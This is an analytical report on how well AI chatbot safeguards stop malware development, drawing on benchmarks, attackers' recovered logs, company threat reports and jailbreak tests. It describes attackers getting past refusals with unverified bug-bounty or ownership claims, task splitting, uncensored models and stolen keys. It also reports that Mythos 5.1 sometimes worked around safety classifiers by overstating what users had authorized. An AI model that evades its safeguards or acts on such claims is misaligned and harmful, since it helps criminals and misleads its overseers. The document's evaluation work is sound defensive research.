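Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if malicious requests are rare enough. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter flags 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are malicious.

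The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all requests that are malicious, r is the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches and f is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. The table shows what happens when the classifier improves. All the numbers are invented, since no company has published the true ones.

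| Malicious requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 48.7% |

Catching every malicious request would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Reducing false flags would raise it much more, but for half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 10,000. That is hard to achieve when legitimate requests closely resemble criminal ones. The share of correct flags would be higher among requests about hacking than among all requests to a chatbot, because a larger proportion of them are malicious. If 1,000 of the million requests were malicious instead of 100, about 8.7% of the original classifier's flags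 would be correct.

In the original example, a flag still raises the chance that a request is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 106, which justifies a closer look but not a ban. If a second check had the same accuracy and made its errors independently, it would leave about 90 malicious requests and 100 legitimate ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. But two classifiers that analyze the same words are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the second check would remove far fewer false alarms.

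Purpose is even harder to infer when malicious and legitimate requests are worded identically. Suppose 20 of 100 malicious requests use exactly the same words as 20,000 legitimate ones. Any fixed rule based on the words alone must flag all 20,020 or none of them. If it flags none, it misses at least 20 of the 100 malicious requests. If it flags them all, it also blocks 20,000 legitimate ones. Telling the two groups apart would take information that the requests don't contain.

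## What real users and offenders obtained

Someone who gets past a chatbot's safeguards may still not get working malware. The code may crash, run without doing what the user wanted, or work on the user's own computer but fail against a real victim. Refusal rates don't measure these failures, but researchers and companies have checked what happened after some requests by running the code, recovering attackers' logs or investigating banned accounts.

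### Four outcomes

A request for malware can lead to an answer, to code that runs, to code that does the intended harm, and to a successful crime. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for the parts of a ransomware program. The chatbot may supply them all, and the assembled program may run on a test machine, but antivirus software might still stop it from locking a victim's files, the intended harm. Even if the program locks the files, the criminal earns nothing if the victim restores them from a backup and refuses to pay.

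Not every crime goes through all of these stages. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from organizations and then threatened to publish it, but did not encrypt anyone's files.

Sources differ in how many of these outcomes they can observe. In *Breaking the Code* (2025), Saha, Chen and colleagues ran programs written by code agents. In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues checked what followed refusals in real ChatGPT conversations. Talos studied attackers' logs. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) and Anthropic's threat reports describe accounts the companies banned.

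| Source | An answer | Code that runs | The intended harm | A successful crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Yes | Yes, on an isolated machine | Judged from the code | No |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Talos | Where the conversation survives | Often | In some cases | Rarely |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | In many cases | In some cases | Theft of data in some cases |

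### From an accepted request to a running program

Saha and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, built the benchmark JAWS-Bench. They put seven models inside OpenHands, an open-source code agent, and gave it the 182 written requests from RMCBench. The agent worked without human input. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether the agent had accepted each request and whether the result was harmful. Automated tools then checked the harmful programs for syntax errors and ran them on an isolated machine.

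On average, the agents accepted 61% of the requests, and 27% of all requests led to a harmful program that ran to the end without an error.

The researchers also tested requests that came with existing code. In one version, the agent's folder held a single malicious file with a gap to fill, and in another it held a malicious project of several files with one function missing. The table gives averages as shares of all requests.

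| What the agent started with | Accepted | Harmful result | No syntax errors | Ran to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written request only | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| One incomplete malicious file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Malicious project with one function missing | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

The single-file test had a higher acceptance rate than the written requests, but a far smaller share of its programs ran. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the single-file requests, but only 7% led to a harmful program that ran. The agents often had trouble editing the file, and at least one attempt to change it failed in about half of the runs. In the test with several files, the user already had almost the whole program, so whether it ran is weak evidence of how much the agent contributed.

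A program that runs to the end doesn't necessarily do harm. Ransomware that looked in the wrong folder and found nothing to encrypt could finish normally and pass the test. A keylogger meant to run until someone stops it might fail because it never finishes. The researchers also restricted the agent's network access for safety, which limited programs designed to attack other computers. They call the programs that ran "deployable", but they didn't test any against a realistic target.

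The models that gave harmful results most often didn't always produce the most code that ran. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave a harmful result for 70% of the written requests, but only 23% led to a program that ran. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gave one for 49% of the requests, and 34% led to a program that ran. *RedCode* (2024), an earlier test of code agents, also found that more capable models tended to write more effective harmful software, so each failure to refuse becomes more serious as models get better at programming.

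Requests without malicious keywords were also more likely to end in a running program. For GPT-4.1, about 28% of them did, compared with roughly 11% of requests with keywords. The two sets of requests were for different programs, as in RMCBench, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Saha and colleagues report the largest relative increase in harmful results for OpenAI's o1, from 19% with keywords to 65% without. The 65% figure is probably a mistake, because o1's overall rate was 23%, which would be consistent with about 26% without keywords.

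Given the openly worded requests, six of the seven models produced harmful code more often inside the OpenHands agent than when the researchers queried them directly. GPT-4.1 was the exception, partly because it asked clarifying questions that nobody was there to answer. Across all seven, the rate was on average 1.6 times as high inside the agent. In some cases, a model first refused, then reversed its decision after the agent software automatically told it to continue. A test that records only the first reply could therefore count a refusal even though the user eventually gets the program.

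When the researchers told the agent in the test with several files to check the request and the files for possible harm before starting, acceptance fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models and hardly changed for Qwen3-235B.

### What users did after a refusal

Khanmohammadi and colleagues looked for refusals in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and checked whether the user later obtained code. The refusal mentioned malware in 34 conversations, and the user later obtained code in 7 of them, or about 21%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%. For refusals of all kinds, the user later obtained code in 112 of 1,859 conversations, or 6%.

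The overall figure mostly concerns subjects other than malware. The researchers sorted refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", so their largest group includes requests that were too big for the model. They also counted any code that came after a refusal, even if it was a harmless substitute for what the user wanted, and they didn't test whether the code would work as malware.

The 21% may also be too high because the researchers began with conversations that contained code, which excludes anyone who was refused and gave up without getting any. Which model refused is also unclear, because the researchers first describe the refusals as coming from their own rerun of the prompts, but then count code that followed the original users' later messages. The result shows at most that some users got code after a refusal, not how often people who wanted malware succeeded.

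Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tested whether refusals make users stop. He compared nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, then checked whether the user sent another message. Refusals reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, and had no clear effect in the other six. In one of those six, more users appeared to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request.

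Even where refusals had the largest effect, they stopped only about 17 more users in every 100. But the prompts covered many kinds of risky content, and people seeking malware may be more or less persistent than the other users. Users who stopped could also have opened a new conversation or tried another company's chatbot, and those who continued may have changed the subject.

### Attackers' own logs

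Talos studied chat logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The hackers often persuaded the models with unverified claims, such as that they owned the equipment involved or were taking part in a bug bounty, a program that pays people for reporting security flaws.

Some models requested evidence of authorization. One replied that testing a company's systems without authorization would be illegal, and requested a link to the bug bounty program or a written agreement. But users sometimes got a model to continue just by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

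In the denial-of-service case, the user said they were testing protection they had developed for their home network. After some questions about the target, the model built the basic tool. The user showed little understanding of how it worked and went back to the model when devices failed to connect properly. Later messages revealed that the devices were Android televisions and that the user apparently controlled nearly 2,000 of them. The model then objected and kept objecting, even though the user insisted that the televisions were virtual machines for a simulation.

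The refusals came too late to keep the tool from the user, but they still had some effect because the user couldn't repair or improve it alone and had to persuade the model again for each change. Talos thinks the user could have started selling attacks if the model had kept cooperating, but doesn't report that any attack took place.

Other cases ended very differently.

| User's aim | The AI's part | Furthest result that Talos observed |
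|---|---|---|
| Collecting passwords and source code from vulnerable servers | Helped build the tools, but no conversation survives | Data from 54 targets, with 9,180 hosts on the target list |
| Breaking into apps on Telegram, a messaging service | One model objected, then an uncensored model did the work | Theft of a database with records of over 1,300 users |
| Guessing a website's passwords | Wrote and ran the tool | No successful login after about 1.9 million attempts |
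| Mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers | Managed the user's servers, with no direct link to the mining software | Up to 582 connected miners and payments to the user's wallet |

The mining operation came closest to a complete, profitable crime, but it also has the weakest evidence that AI contributed. The password tool ran as intended but achieved nothing. Talos found some signs that the tool's user was a legitimate security tester and some that they were not, so this may not have been an attempted crime.

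Users' lack of skill limited what they could achieve even when the model cooperated fully. One user who knew the bulk-email business well, but not programming, had an AI build and run a mailing system. The AI first objected that the planned messages were close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the user claimed the recipients were former customers. The system never worked properly. Its messages failed an authentication check throughout the recorded period, its delivery statistics were implausible, and the AI spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced.

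### Who is missing from the logs

Talos doesn't report how many logs it collected or how many requests they contained, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Its statement that most users persuaded the models to comply applies to the cases it found, not to attackers in general.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain. People who expose their own logs are probably more careless than average, so the sample would leave out many of the most skilled attackers. But people who gave up after a firm refusal may have left little for Talos to find, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Talos also chose its examples to cover a wide range of activity, so they may not be typical of the logs it had.

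It was sometimes hard to tell whether a user was an attacker. One user had given the AI a detailed list of permitted targets from a real bug bounty program, and Talos concluded that the user was probably a legitimate researcher. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, told Axios that he had hoped for "a little bit more protection" but acknowledged that the models also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities professionally.

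### Malware developers in the companies' reports

OpenAI and Anthropic can see conversations on their services that outsiders can't, but they decide which cases to publish. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

The Russian-speaking users in OpenAI's 2025 case wanted a program for controlling other people's computers remotely and tools for stealing passwords. ChatGPT refused their direct requests but then gave them building-block code, and it helped them debug the components over many conversations. Many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows, so at least some of the users were probably capable programmers already.

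OpenAI calls some of what ChatGPT supplied, such as code for disguising programs, "not inherently malicious". But the users also got code to extract passwords saved in browsers, and the combination makes an innocent explanation much less likely, even though that description may be true of each piece. OpenAI couldn't verify what they did with the code outside ChatGPT. It found no evidence that the model had given them capabilities they couldn't have obtained from public sources.

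In another case, OpenAI saw users request short pieces of code and work toward basic prototypes for controlling infected computers, which it compares to malware of low to middling maturity. The closest link to real attacks is in OpenAI's second *Cyber Operation* case (2025), about Korean-language accounts. Their activity overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had linked to phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions, but the overlap doesn't show that the attackers used code from ChatGPT.

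Anthropic attributed much more to its own model in its August 2025 report. A seller in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware and offered the ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. According to Anthropic, the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix complex faults without Claude, yet the product was capable and included ways to evade security software. Anthropic doesn't mention any refusals, how many copies were sold, or whether any buyer used the ransomware in an attack.

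A Russian-speaking developer in the same report understood Windows well but relied on Claude to write the malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic treats this as a sign that the malware may have been in use, but the developer could also have uploaded the files to see whether antivirus programs recognized them.

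Anthropic has stronger evidence of harm in its data extortion case. The attacker may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The attacker used Claude Code to break into networks, copy records and write the ransom notes. Its instructions presented the attacker as an authorized security tester. Anthropic doesn't report whether any victim paid.

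By 2026, Anthropic was describing AI agents that carried out long parts of an attack with little supervision. One Russian espionage group had agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. A single French-speaking activist tracked 42 organizations and gained internal access to at least 14. Anthropic writes that none of the operations in the report depended on an entirely novel technique. The activist did, however, exploit a flaw that nobody had documented before.

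### Convictions

In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man of making malware with generative AI. A criminal court can test evidence about who wrote a program and why, which readers of a company's report can't do. The offense was making the malware, so the conviction is evidence that he got more than a harmless answer from a chatbot, but not that the program harmed anyone.

The malware cases that OpenAI and Anthropic describe end with the company banning accounts and sharing information with other companies or the authorities. Their descriptions may be accurate, but no defendant has had the chance to dispute the companies' view of what the user intended or could have done alone.

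### How much the chatbot added

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about uplift partly because they compare their models with different alternatives. OpenAI asked whether the users obtained anything unavailable from public sources, while Anthropic asked whether the ransomware seller could have built the product without Claude. Both companies could be right, because a person may be unable to build a program even when every technique in it is public knowledge.

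In 2026, Anthropic defined uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and looked at speed, scale and depth. This definition makes sense for skilled attackers, who may gain mostly time. But nobody can observe the same attacker working without AI, so investigators have to judge how much difference it made. Anthropic and OpenAI are also judging their own products. OpenAI has a reason to play down ChatGPT's contribution, and although serious misuse embarrasses Anthropic, reporting it also advertises what Claude can do.

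The availability of unrestricted models limits how much time a commercial model's safeguards can add to an attacker's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program would take someone 100 hours to write alone, 60 with an unrestricted model, and 20 with a commercial model that had no safeguards. If getting around the commercial model's refusals raises the 20 hours to 50, the safeguards add 30 hours. The commercial model still saves 50 hours compared with working alone, but only 10 compared with the unrestricted model. If stricter safeguards raised the total to 80 hours, the attacker would switch to the unrestricted model and need 60, so no safeguard on the commercial model could add more than 40 hours for this person.

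The Telegram case shows that switching to an uncensored model can work, since the model quickly helped to produce a real theft of data. Saha and colleagues also used an uncensored model, with 24 billion parameters, to write the malicious projects for their JAWS-Bench test. Of the 182 projects, 180 passed checks that included an automated malware scan and a manual review. These results suggest that fairly small unrestricted models can write routine malware, though the checks didn't establish that the programs would succeed against a victim.

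OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, though its example is a Chinese influence campaign, not malware. A malware developer could use a commercial model for the difficult but innocent-looking programming and an unrestricted one for the parts that would trigger a refusal. The commercial model's provider would then see only the harmless-looking part.

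Some attackers keep using a commercial model but through a different account. The French-speaking activist used only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers for a month. The activity appeared under the key owners' names and mixed with their ordinary traffic, which made it harder to trace to the attacker.

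## Safeguards beyond the model's refusal

Developers have added safeguards that don't rely on the model detecting a bad purpose in a single message. Some limit what an answer may contain, whoever asks for it. Others check the rest of the conversation, the account's history or the user's identity for information that a reworded request leaves out. All of them can be evaded, but a user who gets past one may still be stopped by another.

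### Limiting what the answer contains

OpenAI trains its newer models to give what it calls safe completions, answers that leave out seriously harmful detail even if the user's intent is unclear. Yuan and colleagues first teach a model to reason about the company's written safety policies. They then use reinforcement learning to reward helpful answers and penalize unsafe ones in proportion to how severe the harm could be. They also reward indirect help, which encourages the model to suggest a safe alternative when it can't do what the user asked.

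In a simplified example, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A complete extortion program might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a bare refusal might score the reverse, so both get a reward of 0. An explanation of how ransomware works, with advice on protecting files, might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward is 0.6, the highest of the three, so the model gradually learns to prefer answers like it.

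If an answer is safe to give even to a criminal, the safeguard doesn't depend on working out whether the user is one. Yuan and colleagues report that safe completions made models safer on dual-use prompts, more helpful overall and less harmful when they did fail. They found this both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, with the older o3. These are the developer's own results, and they cover many subjects, so they don't show how much less help someone writing malware would get.

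Safe completions suit code less well than explanations. A student can learn from a general account of an attack that leaves out the details an attacker needs. But a programmer who asks for a file-encryption routine needs one that runs, so the model must either supply working code or decline, the choice safe completions were meant to avoid. Task splitting also remains a problem.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that leaves unchanged which requests a model refuses, but makes the refusals more explanatory and constructive. A clear refusal avoids giving an attacker a partial answer whose value the model has underestimated. However, the model must still decide which requests to refuse, and it may answer a reworded request that it should refuse.

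### Classifiers that examine the whole exchange

A user who words the first message carefully may reveal the purpose later, for example by asking for a ransom note. A classifier that examines the whole conversation can catch this even if the model overlooks it and keeps helping with the programming task. The classifier can also examine the model's answer. A program that locks someone's files and displays a demand for payment is recognizable as ransomware, however the user described it.

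*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes one way to label conversations for content moderation. The researchers gave a model the full conversation and a long written definition of a category of harm, with examples of what does and doesn't meet it. They counted a conversation as harmful if either the user's intent or the content met the definition. Under this rule, harmful code can trigger a flag even if the user has hidden their intent. But an error in either judgment is enough to cause a false alarm. If each judgment wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the combined rule flags between 1% and 2% of them.

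For users without trusted access, OpenAI's classifiers block some dual-use work that the model itself might agree to do. OpenAI's examples are searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale with AI agents and combining several exploits into a chain. Getting the model to cooperate is therefore not enough for these tasks. A request for a single routine function is much less likely to be blocked, because it resembles neither example.

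OpenAI tests its classifiers on difficult cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators have found, and synthetic examples of behavior it hasn't seen in practice. Experts in cybersecurity and biology check the examples. This is a reasonable way to test whether the classifiers recognize known or foreseeable misuse. But a rewording that no investigator has noticed is unlikely to be in the test set unless someone at OpenAI thought of it.

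Adding a classifier helps most when it makes different mistakes from the model. If a model misses 10% of harmful requests, a classifier misses 20%, and their errors are independent, only 2% of harmful requests get past both. If the classifier instead misses every request that the model misses, 10% get through, the same share as without the classifier. In biology, OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less alike. Separate training could help with cybersecurity too, but neutral wording might still mislead both the model and the classifier.

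According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged requests on cybersecurity and several other subjects. The service then either declined the request or passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and informed the user. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers caught most of the requests.

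Switching to a weaker model limits the help anyone can get with a subject, so it doesn't require a judgment about the user's purpose. It reduces the harm from a criminal's request and still gives an honest user some help. But the classifier has to recognize the subject first, and a request for malware that looks like ordinary programming could stay with the stronger model. The weaker model may also be good enough to write routine malware.

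### Patterns across sessions and accounts

Classifiers that examine only one conversation can't detect a project spread over ten. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so a safeguard that misses one step may still catch a later one.

An account's history can justify a closer look even when no single request would. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is developing malware and that such users are twice as likely as others to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the probability that the user is developing malware from 0.01% to only about 0.02%. If the user makes ten different requests, each with the same two-to-one ratio, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability reaches about 9%. This calculation overstates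 the evidence because it assumes that the requests are independent among honest users, when a professional security tester might make all ten in an afternoon.

For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI has given its monitoring systems more context and made Astra refuse more. These measures don't apply until the company suspects an account, so a new user who makes only neutral requests starts with the standard version of the model.

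OpenAI also tests whether Astra can recognize danger that emerges gradually. In its tests on self-harm and violence, usually no single message reveals harmful intent, but the conversation as a whole can. The company runs these tests with and without a system that collects warning signs from other conversations, and reports significant gains over earlier models. Malware may be a harder case, because the conversations may never become openly hostile.

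Monitoring across sessions also requires the company to keep records and link related requests. Some business customers have agreements that prevent OpenAI from retaining their data, and others reach its models through another company's platform. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026), OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive models in these cases because it knows less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

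*Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use its strongest models (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of equal ability), to help it deal with malicious activity. That is long enough to connect tasks that someone splits over a week, but it may be too short for a project worked on occasionally over several months, unless the company also keeps a summary of earlier warnings.

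The way a developer's software sends requests can create similar gaps. OpenAI has a separate monitoring system for Astra that looks for agents exceeding their users' instructions. When the software sends requests without a persistent conversation identifier, the system can examine each request but can't link them into a complete sequence. This system isn't meant to detect malware developers, but any system that has to reconstruct a split task would face the same difficulty.

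### Access that depends on who is asking

Verified access adds evidence from outside the conversation, such as a user's identity. OpenAI started its program in February 2026 and added more tiers in April. Individuals can verify their identity online, while organizations apply through a company representative. In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its cyber defense program, into two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, including those who analyze malware or test software fixes. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, including validating exploits.

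The public version of Astra came with tighter limits. When it launched in September, OpenAI reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue members. The company has published the share of test tasks that each model completed with the ordinary safeguards and with Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary safeguards | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
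|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defenses | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analyzing and repairing vulnerabilities. The underlying model is the same in each pair of columns, so the differences come from the safeguards rather than ability. An ordinary user of Astra got an exploit in about 2.5% of tasks, while a verified user got one in more than 90%. This gap is strong evidence that OpenAI can make help depend heavily on who is asking. It doesn't show how well the ordinary safeguards resist rewording, because OpenAI designed the tasks to measure useful defensive work, not to disguise a harmful purpose.

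Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol "without its system-level cyber guardrails", which makes it sound less restricted than it is, at least for Astra. OpenAI writes that trusted access doesn't remove monitoring or allow the highest-risk kinds of help. In a separate test of a wider range of cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

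OpenAI's threat model includes criminals who take over a verified user's account. The company requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, and members who haven't done so get the standard version. This requirement makes accounts harder to steal but doesn't stop a member who decides to attack someone.

OpenAI has added further controls for its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, announced on November 5, 2026. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that these customers face extra identity and account security requirements, and that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when someone requests high-risk work. OpenAI also trained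 it to follow customers' instructions about which systems it may touch. This should help honest customers avoid accidental damage, but it gives less protection against a dishonest customer, who could list someone else's system as a permitted target.

Close monitoring is a problem for defenders, whose work often involves secrets. In late October OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and its safeguards against misuse, even if they had chosen not to share data. Some users feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, later told Johnson that members could still opt out of model training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. If so, the dispute was partly about an unclear message. But OpenAI still has to examine some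 of what verified users do to look for misuse.

Confirming that an organization is legitimate also doesn't show what each person in it is doing. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on November 17, reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) a month. OpenAI can be confident that NATO is a legitimate customer, but people could review only a tiny fraction of that activity, so the company has to rely on automated monitoring and on NATO's supervision of its own staff.

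### One model with two sets of safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the two have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organizations get direct access to it. At launch, Anthropic had relaxed the biology safeguards for approved users and planned to do the same for cybersecurity through its Cyber Verification Program.

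The classifiers are especially important because Fable 5.1 has all of Mythos 5.1's abilities. A user who got completely past its extra safeguards would effectively have the restricted model. Anthropic therefore accepts a wide safety margin and expects the classifiers to block some harmless work. It reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 produced at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with lighter safeguards. Fable 5.1 also lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic had partly restricted in Fable 5.

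Anthropic also offers Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. Every customer on the Enterprise plan can use it. Here Anthropic limits what people can do with the model instead of vetting each of them for unrestricted use. A user who can only scan code and receive repairs has fewer opportunities to disguise a request for malware, although a list of vulnerabilities could still help an attacker.

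The system card also reports that, in Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't check somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Attackers often made such claims in the logs that Talos recovered. The stricter classifiers on Fable 5.1 may compensate for this weakness, but only if they don't also give such claims too much weight.

Agents can also look for ways around a safeguard without being asked. When Anthropic monitored its own employees' use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few similar behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. An agent given a harmful task could still do part of the evasion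 for the user.

### Refusal figures in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's most specific published figures are its own measurements from a test of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
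| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |

OpenAI instructed other AI models to write prompts that would get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. It then tested every model on the same prompts, without the classifiers that protect the public service. Astra answered 8.5% of the prompts unsafely, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

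The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that prompts written to defeat older models make those models look weak. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, so Astra didn't do well merely by memorizing that attacker's style. The figures cover cybersecurity in general, including work on exploits, with no separate rate for malware.

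Of the five categories in this test, Astra had its lowest refusal rate in cybersecurity. Its rates in the two biology and two violence categories were between 94.7% and 98.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, had its highest refusal rate in cybersecurity. Harmful purpose may be harder to recognize in computer code than in a question about weapons, which would limit how far training can raise the rate. This explanation is uncertain because the cybersecurity prompts may just have been harder for Astra.

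A model can also refuse many malicious requests because it refuses too much in general. OpenAI cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, including legitimate requests. In its summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports, without giving numbers, that in Claude Code tests the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models did.

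The most useful figures in OpenAI's system card concern biology. SecureBio, an outside organization, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The same two figures for malicious coding would show whether a developer had become better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones or had just become stricter.

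OpenAI also says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. This figure is hard to interpret because "potentially harmful" activity can include legitimate dual-use work, so the increase could come from blocking more criminals, more defenders or both. OpenAI acknowledges that the change causes friction for harmless users and lets people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model.

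OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna with the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6 because it considers these models less dangerous than Astra. That makes sense for attacks that only Astra could carry out. For routine malware, however, a criminal can use whichever capable model refuses least, so Astra's 91.5% is a poor measure of the protection that OpenAI's services provide as a whole.

### The UK institute's test of GPT-5.5

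The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, examined GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that obtained prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query in the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that they developed it in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI had supplied the queries and that the method also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

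Critics say this result shows that all the layers can fail together. Anthropic claims that bypassing one layer doesn't bypass the others. The result counts against that claim as a general rule, although the institute tested a competitor's system. The six hours also have to be spent only once. If the discoverer shared the method with 100 people, the time would average less than four minutes per person, and they wouldn't need the discoverer's skill.

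The developers can point out that specialists needed six hours to find the jailbreak. Most people who want malware have less expertise, and someone who makes many failed attempts on an ordinary account risks being flagged before finding anything. A company can also block a method after learning about it, so a widely shared jailbreak may soon stop working. These protections are weaker against a skilled group that keeps its method secret.

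For certain kinds of malicious request, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It also found that vulnerabilities remained. The difference supports the developers' view that safeguards can make misuse much harder, but other kinds of request may not have become 40 times harder. Six hours of work is also still worthwhile for a criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars.

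OpenAI has since searched for universal jailbreaks on a much larger scale. For GPT-5.6, it used as much computing as one Nvidia A100 chip could do in more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. The model's system card also lists another safeguard test by the institute, after the one in April.

OpenAI reports that previously known jailbreaks no longer led to working exploits with Astra on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with exploits, and it then added protections against them. Four private companies also tried to break Astra's safeguards, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI gave them more information than an ordinary user would have, including which stage of the system had blocked an attempt.

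That is better evidence than a test by OpenAI's staff alone, but OpenAI chose the criteria and published the result. A method had to produce behavior that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and the company then measured how well the model still performed on ExploitBench. Anthropic's statement about Fable 5.1 is also limited. The company said it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones.

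### Why expert tests don't measure ordinary rewording

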